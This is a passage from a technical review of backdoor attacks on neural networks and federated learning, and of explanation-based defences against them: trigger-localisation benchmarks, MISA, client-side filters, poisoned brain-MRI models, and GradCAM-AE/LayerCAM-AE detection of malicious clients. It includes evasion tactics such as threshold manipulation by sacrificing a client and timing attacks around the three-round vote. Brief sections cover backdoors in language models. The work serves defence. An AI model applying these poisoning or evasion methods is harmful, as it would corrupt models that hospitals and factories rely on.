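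Occlusion and feature ablation located the trigger less accurately when it was moved away from the corner. On VGG-16 with the largest trigger, occlusion's IoU was 0.54 in the corner and 0.10 at random positions. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the methods' fixed windows and grids, which can line up with a trigger in the corner but cut through one elsewhere. Backpropagation doesn't use a grid, and its average IoU was higher at random positions (0.51) than in the corner (0.42).

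LIME had the best recovery rate on 14 of the 18 models with eight target labels, but on only 8 of the 18 with one. Trigger size accounts for most of this difference, because the eight-label models all had small triggers, with sides of 20 pixels. Among models with triggers of this size, LIME's average recovery rate is 97% with eight labels and 94% with one, and Grad-CAM's is 68% and 67%.

Like LIME, occlusion and feature ablation run the network many times for each map. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per image on VGG-16.

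Lin and colleagues conclude that repairing triggered images is difficult because a few leftover trigger pixels can still produce the attacker's label. Their recovery rates are probably higher than a system like Februus would achieve, because they restored the original pixels, which a defender has to guess.

### Changing the scoring reverses the ranking

*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) later showed that the ranking depended heavily on how the benchmark converted a heat map into a region. The paper identified three problems. Lin and colleagues had taken absolute values of the gradients for some methods but not others. They had kept every pixel above a fixed threshold, which can select most of one map and almost none of another. They had also scored a rectangle instead of the bright region, which is misleading when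 the trigger has a complicated shape.

The corrected version treats all gradients alike, keeps exactly as many of the brightest pixels as the trigger contains, and computes their IoU with the trigger. Ya and colleagues ran both versions on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German road signs (GTSRB), with four triggers for each dataset. For each trigger, they ranked the seven methods from 1 (best) to 7, then averaged the ranks. The last column comes from a different kind of backdoor, explained below.

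| Method | Original scoring (CIFAR-10 / GTSRB) | Corrected scoring | Corrected scoring, restricted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6.25 / 6.50 | 1.00 / 1.25 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.50 | 2.00 / 2.00 | 2.00 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 2.25 | 3.00 / 2.75 | 3.00 / 3.00 |
| Backpropagation | 5.25 / 2.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 / 3.75 | 4.75 / 4.50 | 4.50 / 4.00 |
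| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 3.75 | 4.50 / 5.00 | 5.00 / 6.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 6.50 | 7.00 / 7.00 | 7.00 / 6.00 |

LIME moved from joint last to first, although the networks and the purpose of the heat maps stayed the same. When the trigger was a small square in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, LIME's IoU rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Ya and colleagues found that the fixed threshold had the largest effect of the three problems.

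Grad-CAM still ranked last, with an IoU of at most 0.012 under the corrected scoring. Its coarse map probably explains much of this. The square trigger covers only 3 by 3 pixels, so a high score requires the nine brightest pixels of a stretched, blurry map to fall on the same nine pixels. A map that is bright over the whole corner could score zero and still be useful to a defender.

*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024) raises the same concern about benchmarks in general. It lists factors that can distort a comparison, including the post-processing of a method's scores and the choice of which model prediction to explain.

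### Making the network rely on the trigger alone

A benchmark can also fail because its scoring assumes that the network uses the entire planted trigger and nothing else. Ya and colleagues point out that a network may learn to respond to only part of the trigger, in which case a heat map that highlights just that part is correct but gets a low IoU.

They tested the assumption by searching for other patterns that activate the backdoor. Starting from random noise, they optimised 1,000 patterns for each network to produce the target label. Many of the resulting patterns lay far from the original trigger but activated the backdoor more strongly, which showed that the backdoor had generalised beyond the planted trigger.

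These substitute patterns also changed the ranking. On the road signs, feature ablation's average rank improved from 2.75 to 1.33, while LIME's worsened from 1.25 to 3.00. LIME's IoU was at least 0.88 for every planted trigger but at most 0.34 for the three substitutes. These low scores may somewhat understate LIME's accuracy, since the network may respond to only part of a substitute pattern too. Even so, LIME's near-perfect results do not extend to everything that can set off a backdoor.

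To obtain a more reliable answer key, Ya and colleagues trained networks to ignore the substitutes. Each round of training has two stages. The first searches for a pattern $t'$ that activates the backdoor but overlaps the real trigger $t$ by no more than 5%. The second adjusts the network to reduce the sum of three errors:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \ell(f(x \text{ with } t), y_t) + \ell(f(x \text{ with } t'), y)$$

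Here $f$ is the network, $x$ a clean image, $y$ its correct label and $y_t$ the attacker's label. The first two terms are the same as in an ordinary backdoor. The third trains the network to give the correct label despite the substitute pattern. Repeating the search in every round removes new substitutes as they emerge.

On CIFAR-10, only 42% of the effective patterns that one search method found in an ordinary backdoored network overlapped substantially with the trigger, compared with 100% in the restricted network. For two other search methods, which were not used in the training, the share rose from 10% to 100% and from 19% to 83%.

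The restriction reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 91.7% to 78.3%. Ya and colleagues consider this loss acceptable in a network used only to evaluate explanation methods. But an attacker would avoid such a noticeable loss, so real backdoored networks are more likely to resemble the ordinary ones, which have many possible triggers.

Under the corrected scoring, the restricted networks produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary ones (last column of the table). Correcting the scoring had a far greater effect than changing the training.

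### A simple baseline and the benchmarks of 2026

IoU also needs a baseline, because a patch stuck on a photograph has sharp edges that an algorithm can find without using the network. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) compared a range of explanation methods with a plain edge detector on 100 images with trigger patches. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. LIME, feature ablation and a few others did better on average, but not by much. Occlusion also did well in the corrected ranking, but according to the paper it has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

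Benchmarks published in 2026 use planted backdoors to test different kinds of explanation. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) takes a triggered image and looks for the training images that caused the network's response. It poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with 3-by-3-pixel triggers, a different one for each class, and its best method retrieved nearly all the relevant poisoned examples. This would help trace an attack to its source, but a federated learning server does not have the training images to search.

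*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) does the same for language models and confirms that the choice of what to explain matters. One method, TracIn, scored 0.872 out of 1 at ranking the responsible training examples when used to explain the model's score for the answer, but only 0.481 when used to explain the error on the whole response. Removing the top 10% of examples in the better ranking cut the attack success rate from 80.9% to about 5%.

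In *LLM Forensics* (2026), the trigger makes a language model switch to French. Some internal features late in the network get high attribution scores because they help produce French text, even though changing them does not control the backdoor. A high score can therefore indicate a consequence of the backdoor instead of its cause, so the scores need to be checked by changing the features and observing the effect on the backdoor. Restoring pixels in the image benchmarks serves the same purpose.

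### MISA: looking for unusual attributions

A defender does not have an answer key. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, designed a detector for this situation. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target label and needs only the network and a small set of clean images. Its basic idea is that a trigger produces misattributions, meaning importance scores unlike those of clean images. It processes an incoming image in three stages:

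1. MISA computes an importance score for every pixel with respect to the label that the network predicted. The experiments use DeepSHAP, a fast way to estimate SHAP scores for neural networks.
2. A one-class classifier, which has learned from clean images alone what a normal map looks like, decides whether this map is unusual. If not, MISA moves on to the next layer of the network.
3. If the map is unusual, MISA keeps the features whose score is more than two standard deviations above the map's mean. It inserts them into 100 clean images from other classes. If at least half of these images take the suspicious label, MISA reports a trigger.

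The third stage is much like SentiNet's paste test, except that MISA can also apply it inside the network. It copies the suspicious values into an intermediate layer while the network processes a clean image. This matters for triggers that change the whole image slightly, since no small group of pixels would transfer their effect.

Kiourti and colleagues tune the second stage to miss very few triggers, so it also flags most clean images. The third stage clears most of these, reducing the false alarm rate from 71.5% to 0.5% on MNIST, but only from 71.1% to 18.8% on GTSRB.

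MISA was tested on about 400 backdoored networks trained on four sets of small images. The table shows how many triggered images MISA caught when it examined only the pixels and when it also examined intermediate layers.

| Trigger | Pixels only | With intermediate layers |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, 3 by 3 pixels | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| Patch, 8 by 8 pixels | 74.3% | 94.0% |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1% | 89.1% |
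| Spread-out pattern | 67.8% | 97.6% |
| Instagram filter | 0.3% | 94.0% |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| *Clean images wrongly flagged* | 2.8% | 14.7% |

Triggers in the centre of an image are hard to detect because attribution maps of clean images are often bright there too, so the scores look less unusual. With pixel scores alone, MISA missed almost every filter and smooth pattern. Using scores from intermediate layers revealed both, but made false alarms on clean images about five times as common.

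Detection depended heavily on which layer MISA analyzed. In a separate test on road-sign networks, it detected 98.9% of the triggered images using layer 12 but only 0.2% using layer 20. MISA therefore tries the layers in turn, and each additional layer adds another chance of a false alarm. The full procedure takes about 91 times as long as classifying the image, or 93 to 290 milliseconds in these experiments.

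MISA also assumes that the attacker only poisons training data, but a malicious client in federated learning also controls its own training. An attacker with that control could penalise high scores on the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues expect this to be slow and to reduce the attack's success, but they did not test it.

### Grad-CAM against DeepSHAP

Kiourti and colleagues also replaced DeepSHAP with Grad-CAM on one road-sign network with a square trigger. The detector's catch rate for triggered images fell from 100% to 70.7%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.2% to 4.3%. In their example image, the region Grad-CAM selected left out most of the trigger.

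The Grad-CAM version also skipped the second stage, but that cannot explain the missed triggers. Without that stage, every image goes straight to the insertion test, so there is one fewer step at which a trigger can be missed. When Kiourti and colleagues removed the stage from the DeepSHAP version on 23 other networks, detection rose slightly, from 97.8% to 99.4%, and false alarms rose from 12.7% to 19.1%. So the missed triggers are probably due to Grad-CAM's map, while the extra false alarms may be due to the missing stage. The comparison covered only one network and one type of trigger, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods.

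### When the trigger and the target label are unknown

The benchmarks supply information that a defender lacks. Every image they score contains a trigger, so they cannot measure false alarms. The corrected scoring also uses the trigger's true size to decide how many pixels to keep. MISA has to estimate that size from the scores and decide whether there is a trigger. It still catches most triggers, but it wrongly flags about one clean image in seven. A defender also doesn't know the target label, but this is a smaller problem because the network's prediction for a triggered image normally reveals it.

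Grad-CAM did poorly both in the corrected benchmark and in MISA, so its weakness with small triggers does not seem to depend on how much the tester knows. LIME's first place is less certain to hold elsewhere. It depended on knowing the trigger's size, and LIME lost it when substitute patterns were used. Kiourti and colleagues did not try LIME or occlusion in MISA. Neither benchmark included DeepSHAP among its seven methods.

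A defender who has only clean images has no trigger to locate and no suspicious label to explain, so *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* (2020) looks for evidence in the network's neurons. It found that neurons with high attribution for triggered images also have significant attribution towards the target class when the image is clean. Its detector gradually increases the activity of high-attribution neurons, records how the accuracy for each class changes, and uses a second network to classify the model as backdoored or clean based on these changes. This can identify a compromised model before anyone uses the trigger, but it does not show what the trigger looks like.

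People struggle to identify an unknown trigger even with tools made for the purpose. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) cites an earlier benchmark in which crowdworkers using such tools chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

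## Experiments at the clients: filters that pair a classifier with an explanation method

SentiNet, Februus and MISA were designed for a single model with a single owner. In federated learning, each client could run its own detector, but many clients lack the expertise to build one, and some may be working for the attacker.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Attack by Federated Filters for Industrial IoT Applications* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence for the industrial internet of things (IoT), which consists of networked sensors, cameras and machines, for example in factories. The server builds the detectors, called filters, and the clients run them.

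### Filters from the server

The defence has four steps:

1. The server builds several filters, each with an explanation method. *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security* (2022) describes them as a mix of classifiers and explanation models that the server trains.
2. The server sends the filters to the clients at random.
3. Each client uses its filter to recognise inputs that contain a trigger.
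4. The client repairs the suspicious inputs by a strategy called blur-label-flipping, so that it can still use them. Despite the name, this is part of the defence and not the label-flipping attack.

The filters check inputs when a client wants to classify them. *FL-PBM* (2026) also places its defence at the clients, but it blurs suspect training images before training starts.

Hou and colleagues report that their filters recognised backdoor inputs with up to 99% accuracy, and that the repaired victim's model was up to 88% accurate on the suspicious samples. Neither the paper's abstract nor the survey names the classifiers, explanation methods, datasets or triggers, gives results for individual filters, or describes the steps of blur-label-flipping.

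The 88% is hard to judge without the model's accuracy on clean inputs. If that accuracy is 90%, the repair restores almost all the accuracy lost to the trigger, but if it is 99%, accuracy on the repaired inputs is still 11 percentage points lower. Februus, by comparison, brought accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images to within one percentage point of the accuracy on clean ones.

### Why clients receive different filters

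An attacker who controls a client also gets a filter and can run it as often as necessary. If all clients had the same filter, the attacker could try one trigger after another until the filter missed one, and that trigger would get past every other client's filter. Hou and colleagues distribute several filters at random to stop advanced attackers from evading the defence this way.

As an invented example, suppose there are five filters, and the attacker has found a trigger that always evades the one on its own client. Each of the other four catches this trigger 95% of the time. The victim has a one in five chance of having the same filter as the attacker, so the trigger gets through with probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, whereas it would always get through if every client had the attacker's filter.

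Attackers with several clients can collect several filters. If the server picks one of $K$ filters independently for each client, and the attacker controls $m$ clients, the probability that the attacker holds a copy of the victim's filter is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^m$$

With five filters, this is 20% for one malicious client, 67% for five and 89% for ten. The attacker still has to find one trigger that evades all the filters it holds, which becomes harder the more filters it holds.

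The example also depends on the filters having different weaknesses. If five classifiers all use Grad-CAM maps, they might all miss a trigger that Grad-CAM fails to locate, and distributing them randomly would then help little. A mixture of explanation methods should do better, because different methods miss different triggers.

Distributing explanation methods may also help the attacker directly. *A Survey on XAI for 5G and Beyond Security* warns that attackers can use explanations to learn how a model works and can also falsify the explanations.

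### What 99% accuracy means when triggers are rare

Nearly all of a client's inputs are clean, so a large share of a filter's alarms can be false even when its accuracy is 99%. Suppose a filter flags 99% of triggered inputs (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of clean ones (its specificity), and a client classifies 10,000 inputs, 100 of which contain the trigger. The filter catches 99 of the triggered inputs. It also flags 1% of the 9,900 clean inputs, which is another 99, so half of its alarms are false.

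If $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ the specificity and $p$ the share of inputs with a trigger, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The table applies this formula to the same filter with more and fewer triggers.

| Triggered inputs among 10,000 | Triggers caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 990 | 90 | 92% |
| 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
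| 10 | about 10 | about 100 | 9% |
| 1 | about 1 | about 100 | 1% |

A filter with 99% accuracy may not have 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. On a test set in which half the inputs have a trigger, a filter with 98% sensitivity and 100% specificity is 99% accurate, and so is one with 100% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 have a trigger, the first filter would catch 98 triggers with no false alarms, while the second would catch all 100 but raise 198 false alarms. A filter that never flagged anything would also be 99% accurate on those 10,000 inputs.

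Repairing the flagged inputs makes false alarms less harmful. In the earlier example of a filter with 99% sensitivity and specificity, assume that the backdoor always works, that the model classifies all unrepaired clean inputs correctly, and that it classifies 88% of repaired inputs correctly, whether or not they contained a trigger. The filter then reduces the client's wrong answers from 100 to about 25: one from the missed trigger and 12% of the 198 repaired inputs. If the client discarded the flagged inputs instead, it would lose all 198.

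Under these assumptions, the filter reduces the total number of errors only if more than about 14 inputs in 10,000 carry the trigger. Without an attack, it adds about 12 errors per 10,000 inputs. The filter may still be worth using, because the attacker chooses which errors a backdoor causes and will usually choose harmful ones.

### Brain scans: how fine-tuning affects the backdoor

*Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing* (Coduri, 2025), a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, describes the attack much more fully. It uses Grad-CAM to show a person what a backdoored model relies on, but does not build an automatic filter. Its experiments compare models trained in one place with models trained by federated averaging.

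The data were 7,023 brain MRI scans, 1,311 of them reserved for testing. Each scan shows one of three kinds of tumour or no tumour. The trigger was a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the lower right of the scan, on the head rather than the black background. It was meant to make the model answer "no tumour", which Coduri chose as the most dangerous error for a patient.

Coduri attacked VGG-16, which has about 134 million weights, and MobileNetV2, which has about 2 million. Both networks had already been trained to classify ordinary photographs and were then fine-tuned for the medical task in one of two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Classifier-only fine-tuning freezes the convolutional layers and trains only the part that turns their features into a label.

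In the first experiments, training took place on one machine and 10% of the training scans were poisoned.

| Network | Fine-tuning | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean scans, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Full | 99.89% | 97.99% → 80.17% |
| MobileNetV2 | Full | 98.90% | 99.16% → 97.10% |
| VGG-16 | Classifier only | 9.27% | 94.54% → 89.24% |
| MobileNetV2 | Classifier only | 30.68% | 81.42% → 78.57% |

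Freezing the convolutional layers made the attack much less effective. Coduri attributes this to the early layers, which can learn to detect the white square during full fine-tuning but, when frozen, keep responding to the features they learned from photographs. Some of the remaining attack success is probably ordinary error, since a weaker model misses some tumours even without a trigger.

Freezing has a price. MobileNetV2 lost almost 18 percentage points of accuracy even without an attack, which a hospital might not accept. VGG-16 lost only about 3.5. (Its sharp drop under attack with full fine-tuning may be partly due to too large a step size. Coduri used a smaller one in later runs.)

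An attacker can overcome the frozen layers by poisoning more data, but this makes the attack easier to detect. Attack success above 80% required poisoning 60% of the training scans, at which point accuracy on clean scans had fallen to about 50%. Backdoors usually don't show up on a clean test set, but this drop would. Coduri suggests treating it as a warning sign, provided someone has a test set they know to be clean.

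### One malicious client or two

The federated experiments had four clients, all of which took part in each of 20 rounds. Coduri tested 96 combinations of network, fine-tuning method, number of malicious clients, share of poisoned data and data distribution (IID or non-IID). The table gives the results for IID data when each malicious client poisoned 60% of its training scans.

| Network and fine-tuning | One malicious client: attack success / clean accuracy | Two malicious clients: attack success / clean accuracy |
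|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, full | 44.5% / 90.4% | 99.9% / 89.6% |
| MobileNetV2, full | 69.3% / 97.1% | 97.1% / 96.3% |
| VGG-16, classifier only | 12.3% / 82.8% | 24.3% / 78.0% |
| MobileNetV2, classifier only | 30.1% / 67.0% | 58.2% / 56.0% |

With full fine-tuning, adding a second malicious client made the backdoor almost completely reliable and barely reduced accuracy. One client that poisoned 60% of its data contributed 684 triggered scans, and two clients that each poisoned 30% contributed 685 between them. Attack success was still much higher with two clients, at 99.1% compared with 44.5% on VGG-16 and 92.8% compared with 69.3% on MobileNetV2, so the extra poisoned images were not the main reason for the improvement.

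The server averages updates, so poisoned updates affect the global model more when two of the four clients submit them than when only one does. A lone client cannot make up for this by poisoning more of its data. When it raised the poisoned share from 60% to 90%, attack success fell to 29.3% on VGG-16 and 40.5% on MobileNetV2. Coduri suspects that such an extreme update conflicts with the honest ones, which then partly cancel it. However, these attackers submitted updates of normal size, and a lone client that enlarged its update, as in model replacement, might succeed considerably more often.

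The pattern was similar with moderately non-IID data (α = 1). With full fine-tuning of VGG-16, one malicious client achieved about 18% to 19% attack success, while two clients achieved 99% with only 30% of their data poisoned.

Some of the highest attack success rates under classifier-only fine-tuning do not reflect a working backdoor. With two malicious clients and 90% of their data poisoned, MobileNetV2 had an attack success rate of 99.6% on IID data, but its accuracy on clean scans was only 31.2%, which a hospital would notice at once. Scans without a tumour make up 30.9% of the test set, so the model must have been predicting "no tumour" for nearly every scan, with or without the white square.

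### What the heat maps showed

Coduri first computed Grad-CAM maps for the centrally trained, fully fine-tuned MobileNetV2. For a scan of a glioma, a type of brain tumour, the map was bright on a medically relevant area. When the same scan included the white square, the bright area moved to the square and the model classified the scan as "no tumour". The maps for a scan of a pituitary tumour changed in the same way.

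Coduri also compared heat maps from two versions of MobileNetV2 for the same triggered scan of a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. After full fine-tuning, the square was very bright on the map and the model missed the tumour. After classifier-only fine-tuning, the square was much fainter and the model correctly classified the scan as meningioma.

In the federated test, two of the four clients poisoned half of their non-IID data, and both networks were fully fine-tuned. VGG-16 had an attack success rate of 99.6% and a clean accuracy of 90.3%, while MobileNetV2 had 91.6% and 96.7%. Both networks labelled a meningioma scan containing the trigger "no tumour", and both heat maps showed the square.

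These results are consistent with Grad-CAM ranking last in the corrected benchmark, because a doctor only needs to see that the bright area is in the wrong place.

Coduri shows a handful of example scans and reports no detection rate or false alarm rate. All the clean scans among the examples contain tumours, so they do not show what the heat map for a healthy brain looks like. A hospital would need that comparison most, because when a model answers "no tumour", a doctor has to decide whether its heat map looks normal for a brain with no tumour to highlight. If the map for a healthy brain often has a bright spot away from the centre, a trigger would be much harder to recognise.

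The white square was also visible. Coduri chose it to simplify the experiments and acknowledges that attackers can make triggers that people cannot see. The thesis leaves testing invisible triggers and automating the reading of the heat maps to future work. One proposal is to train a second network to judge whether a heat map indicates a trigger.

### Why a caught input does not identify the attacker

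When a filter correctly flags a triggered input, the client learns that the global model probably has a backdoor, but not who put it there. All clients have the same global model, so the trigger works as well on an honest client's copy as on the attacker's.

Suppose that client 7 in a group of ten factories plants a backdoor that responds to a yellow sticker. Months later, a camera at client 2 photographs a part with a yellow sticker on it, and client 2's filter flags the image. Client 2 is innocent, and nothing in the image or its heat map links the backdoor to client 7. Whoever attached the sticker may not belong to any of the ten factories. If the trigger is a natural feature, such as the racing stripes in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiment, it may appear in an image without anyone having placed it there.

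Finding client 7 requires evidence from the clients' updates. In FedGame, a defence described by Li and colleagues, the server tries to reconstruct a trigger from the global model, adds it to the examples in a small dataset of its own, and tests each client's model on them. The more often a model gives the attacker's label, the less weight the server gives that client in the average.

The server could use a trigger caught by a filter instead of the reconstructed one. The client would have to send the server the suspicious region, but not necessarily the whole image, which may be private. The server would also need the individual updates from around the time the backdoor entered the global model. For example, in the round when it entered, client 7's model might respond to the trigger in 95% of triggered images and the other nine models in almost none. A few rounds later, all ten models might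 respond to the trigger, so a server that had deleted the early updates could no longer make this comparison.

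## Experiments at the server: comparing heat maps from clients' models

Jingjing Zheng and her co-authors look for malicious clients by comparing heat maps from the clients' models. The server runs one clean probe image through every model, computes a heat map for each, and leaves out the clients whose maps look unusual. *GradCAM-AE* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses Grad-CAM to compute the maps. *Exploring Visual Explanations for Defending Federated Learning against Poisoning Attacks* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses LayerCAM, in a system called LayerCAM-AE. AE stands for autoencoder, the type of neural network that scores the maps. Both papers test untargeted poisoning, so their results apply to backdoors only indirectly.

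### An attack that stays close to the honest updates

Many defences treat an update as a long list of numbers and reject any list that lies too far from the others. The attacker in these experiments knows this. It intercepts honest updates and uses them to find the most damaging update that still lies within an acceptable distance:

$$\max_{w'} F(w_g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w' - w_g \rVert \le r$$

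Here $w'$ is the malicious client's model, $w_g$ is the global model that results from including it, $F$ is the global model's error, and $r$ is the largest distance that the attacker thinks the server will tolerate.

The attack succeeds against distance-based defences because two changes of the same size can have very different effects on a network's output. Multi-Krum, which scores each update by its distance from its neighbours, caught between 3% and 13.5% of the malicious updates in the GradCAM-AE experiments. With two malicious clients among 20, picking clients at random would do about as well. A heat map reflects how the weights process an image, so it may reveal a harmful change that the distance does not.

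### From an update to a flag

GradCAM-AE and LayerCAM-AE differ only in how they compute the heat map. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It takes a probe image from its own test set, which covers all the classes in the clients' data.
2. It loads each client's weights into the network in turn, runs the probe image and computes a heat map from the last convolutional layer.
3. It trains an autoencoder on all the maps from that round. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then tries to rebuild the input from the code. The experiments used a hidden layer of 128 units and 200 passes through the maps.
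4. It measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilt each client's map.
5. It flags every client whose error exceeds a threshold.

If $L_l(i,j)$ is client $l$'s heat map and $L'_l(i,j)$ the rebuilt version, both with $B \times H$ cells, the reconstruction error is the average difference per cell:

$$R_l = \frac{1}{BH}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left| L_l(i,j) - L'_l(i,j) \right|$$

The threshold is the mean of all the clients' errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the errors are spread:

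$$\delta = \bar{R} + \lambda\,\sigma, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}(R_l - \bar{R})^2}$$

$N$ is the number of clients, including malicious ones, and the operator chooses the coefficient $\lambda$. The threshold changes from round to round with the errors.

The server has no set of maps known to come from honest clients, so the autoencoder trains on the malicious maps too. The method relies on the autoencoder learning the common pattern well and the rare one badly. The design doesn't guarantee this, because a layer of 128 units has enough room to store 20 maps exactly. Zheng and colleagues rule out overfitting because 200 passes over 20 maps amount to 4,000 training maps, but every pass uses the same 20 maps.

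### Two flags in three rounds

A single flag may be a mistake, so every third round the server leaves out of the average any client it has flagged in at least two of the last three rounds. In the other rounds, it leaves out the clients it flagged that round.

The formula printed in both papers reverses the vote by counting the rounds in which a client looked honest and removing the client if the count reaches two. The accompanying text makes the intended rule clear. *A Novel Defense Against Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of LayerCAM-AE with the same reversed formula. The first version of GradCAM-AE, called GCAMA in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning Using Gradient-Weighted Class Activation Mapping* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), had no vote.

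If the server wrongly flags an honest client with probability $q$ in each round, independently of the other rounds, the client loses the vote with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3 = 3q^2 - 2q^3$$

For $q$ = 5%, this is only 0.7%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. The published algorithm takes the probe image as an input, which suggests that it uses the same image for the whole run. An honest client whose data lack that image's class could then look unusual in every round, and voting would not help it.

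An attacker can also exploit the vote by behaving honestly for two rounds and attacking in the third. The client then has only one flag when the server votes, so its malicious update enters the average. This may matter little for untargeted poisoning, because the next two rounds can repair some of the damage. It matters more for backdoors, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one enlarged update in one round to insert one. The server could prevent this by excluding flagged clients in every round and using the vote only to decide on permanent removal.

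### How far above the mean an attacker can be

The LayerCAM-AE paper lists the average reconstruction error of each of 24 clients over 100 rounds. The 21 honest clients all had errors of 0.006 or 0.007, and the three malicious ones had 0.214, about 30 times as much. Taking 0.007 for every honest client gives

$$\bar{R} = \frac{21 \times 0.007 + 3 \times 0.214}{24} = 0.033$$

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{21 \times (0.007 - 0.033)^2 + 3 \times (0.214 - 0.033)^2}{24}} = 0.068$$

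The attackers' values are 0.181 above the mean, or 2.65 standard deviations. With a coefficient of 1.5, the threshold is about 0.14 and the server catches all three attackers. With a coefficient of 3, the threshold would be about 0.24 and the server would catch none, despite the thirtyfold difference.

Making the malicious maps even stranger would not help, because the attackers' errors also raise the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose a share $p$ of the clients are attackers with error $b$, and the rest are honest with error $a$. The mean is then $a + p(b-a)$, so the attackers lie $(1-p)(b-a)$ above it. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(b-a)$. Dividing one by the other gives

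$$\frac{(1-p)(b-a)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,(b-a)} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

The difference between the errors cancels out, so the result depends only on $p$, the share of clients that are attackers. With 3 attackers among 24 clients, $p$ is 1/8 and the result is $\sqrt{7}$ ≈ 2.65. The result is 3 for 2 attackers among 20 clients, 1.22 for 8 among 20, and 1 when half the clients are attackers.

In this ideal case, the server catches every attacker if $\lambda$ is smaller than this value and none if it is larger. A given coefficient therefore works only if the share of attackers is below $1/(1+\lambda^2)$. The table shows this limit alongside the results Zheng and colleagues published for five coefficients. They do not name the network or dataset, but their figures are consistent with three attackers among 24 clients.

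| Coefficient λ | Most attackers caught among 24 clients (ideal case) | Malicious clients caught in the experiment | Honest clients flagged in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 100% | 31.9% |
| 1.0 | 11 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 7 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 4 | 100% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 3 | 83.3% | 0% |

The formula predicts the drop at 2.5. The attackers can be at most 2.65 standard deviations above the mean on average, so small differences between clients are enough to push some attackers below the threshold. In the ideal case, honest clients lie below the mean and the server would flag none of them, so the honest clients' errors must have varied more in this experiment than in the worked example to cause the false alarms at 0.5.

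Zheng and colleagues recommend starting with a coefficient between 1 and 2, which is hard to reconcile with their results for 12 attackers among 24 clients. If the attackers were identical, their errors would lie exactly one standard deviation above the mean. The server flags only errors above the threshold, so any coefficient of 1 or more would miss all of them. Yet increasing the number of attackers from three to 12 lowered the global model's accuracy by at most 8.1 percentage points. For a variant without the autoencoder, the largest drop was 50 points.

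The paper does not give the coefficient for this test. It may have been below 1, or the attackers' errors may have differed enough for some to exceed the threshold. The paper reports only the model's accuracy, so the number of attackers caught is unknown. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes fewer malicious clients than honest ones. When half the maps are malicious, the autoencoder may learn the malicious pattern just as readily as the honest one.

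GradCAM-AE was given a less extreme version of this test, with 8 attackers among 20 clients. Its accuracy was at most 7.6 points lower than with 2 attackers. With a coefficient of 1.5, it would have missed 8 identical attackers, so the coefficient was probably lower or the attackers were not identical.

Attackers who know the rule could sacrifice one client, using its large error to raise the threshold and protect the others. In a hypothetical example, 21 honest clients have errors of 0.007, one malicious client has an error of 0.6 and two other malicious clients have errors of 0.1. The mean is 0.039 and the standard deviation is 0.120, so a coefficient of 1.5 gives a threshold of 0.219. The server removes the first attacker but keeps the other two, although their errors are about 14 times those of the honest clients. A threshold based on the median would be harder to manipulate, because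 a few extreme values barely change the median.

### Detection rates

The GradCAM-AE experiments had 18 honest and two malicious clients and ran for 100 rounds. They covered two datasets, CIFAR-10 and German road signs (GTSRB), and two networks, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large, with IID and non-IID data. GradCAM-AE flagged every malicious client in all eight combinations. Its precision, the share of flagged clients that were malicious, was 94.3% for ResNet-18 on non-IID CIFAR-10 and at least 99% in the other seven.

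Other attacks were only slightly harder to detect. GradCAM-AE caught 98.5% of the malicious clients in the MPAF attack, which enlarges its updates, and all of them in the Fang attack, which changes the direction of the updates. The detection rate was 95.5% when the attacker modified 20% of a model's weights and 100% when it modified half. Zheng and colleagues explain that a model with more modified weights deviates more from honest clients' models.

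The LayerCAM-AE experiments used 21 honest and three malicious clients and larger networks (ResNet-50 and RegNetY-800MF). They also used two other datasets, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes). The table shows the non-IID results, with the Dirichlet parameter at 0.5. LayerCAM-Krum is the variant without the autoencoder, in which the server compares LayerCAM maps by distance.

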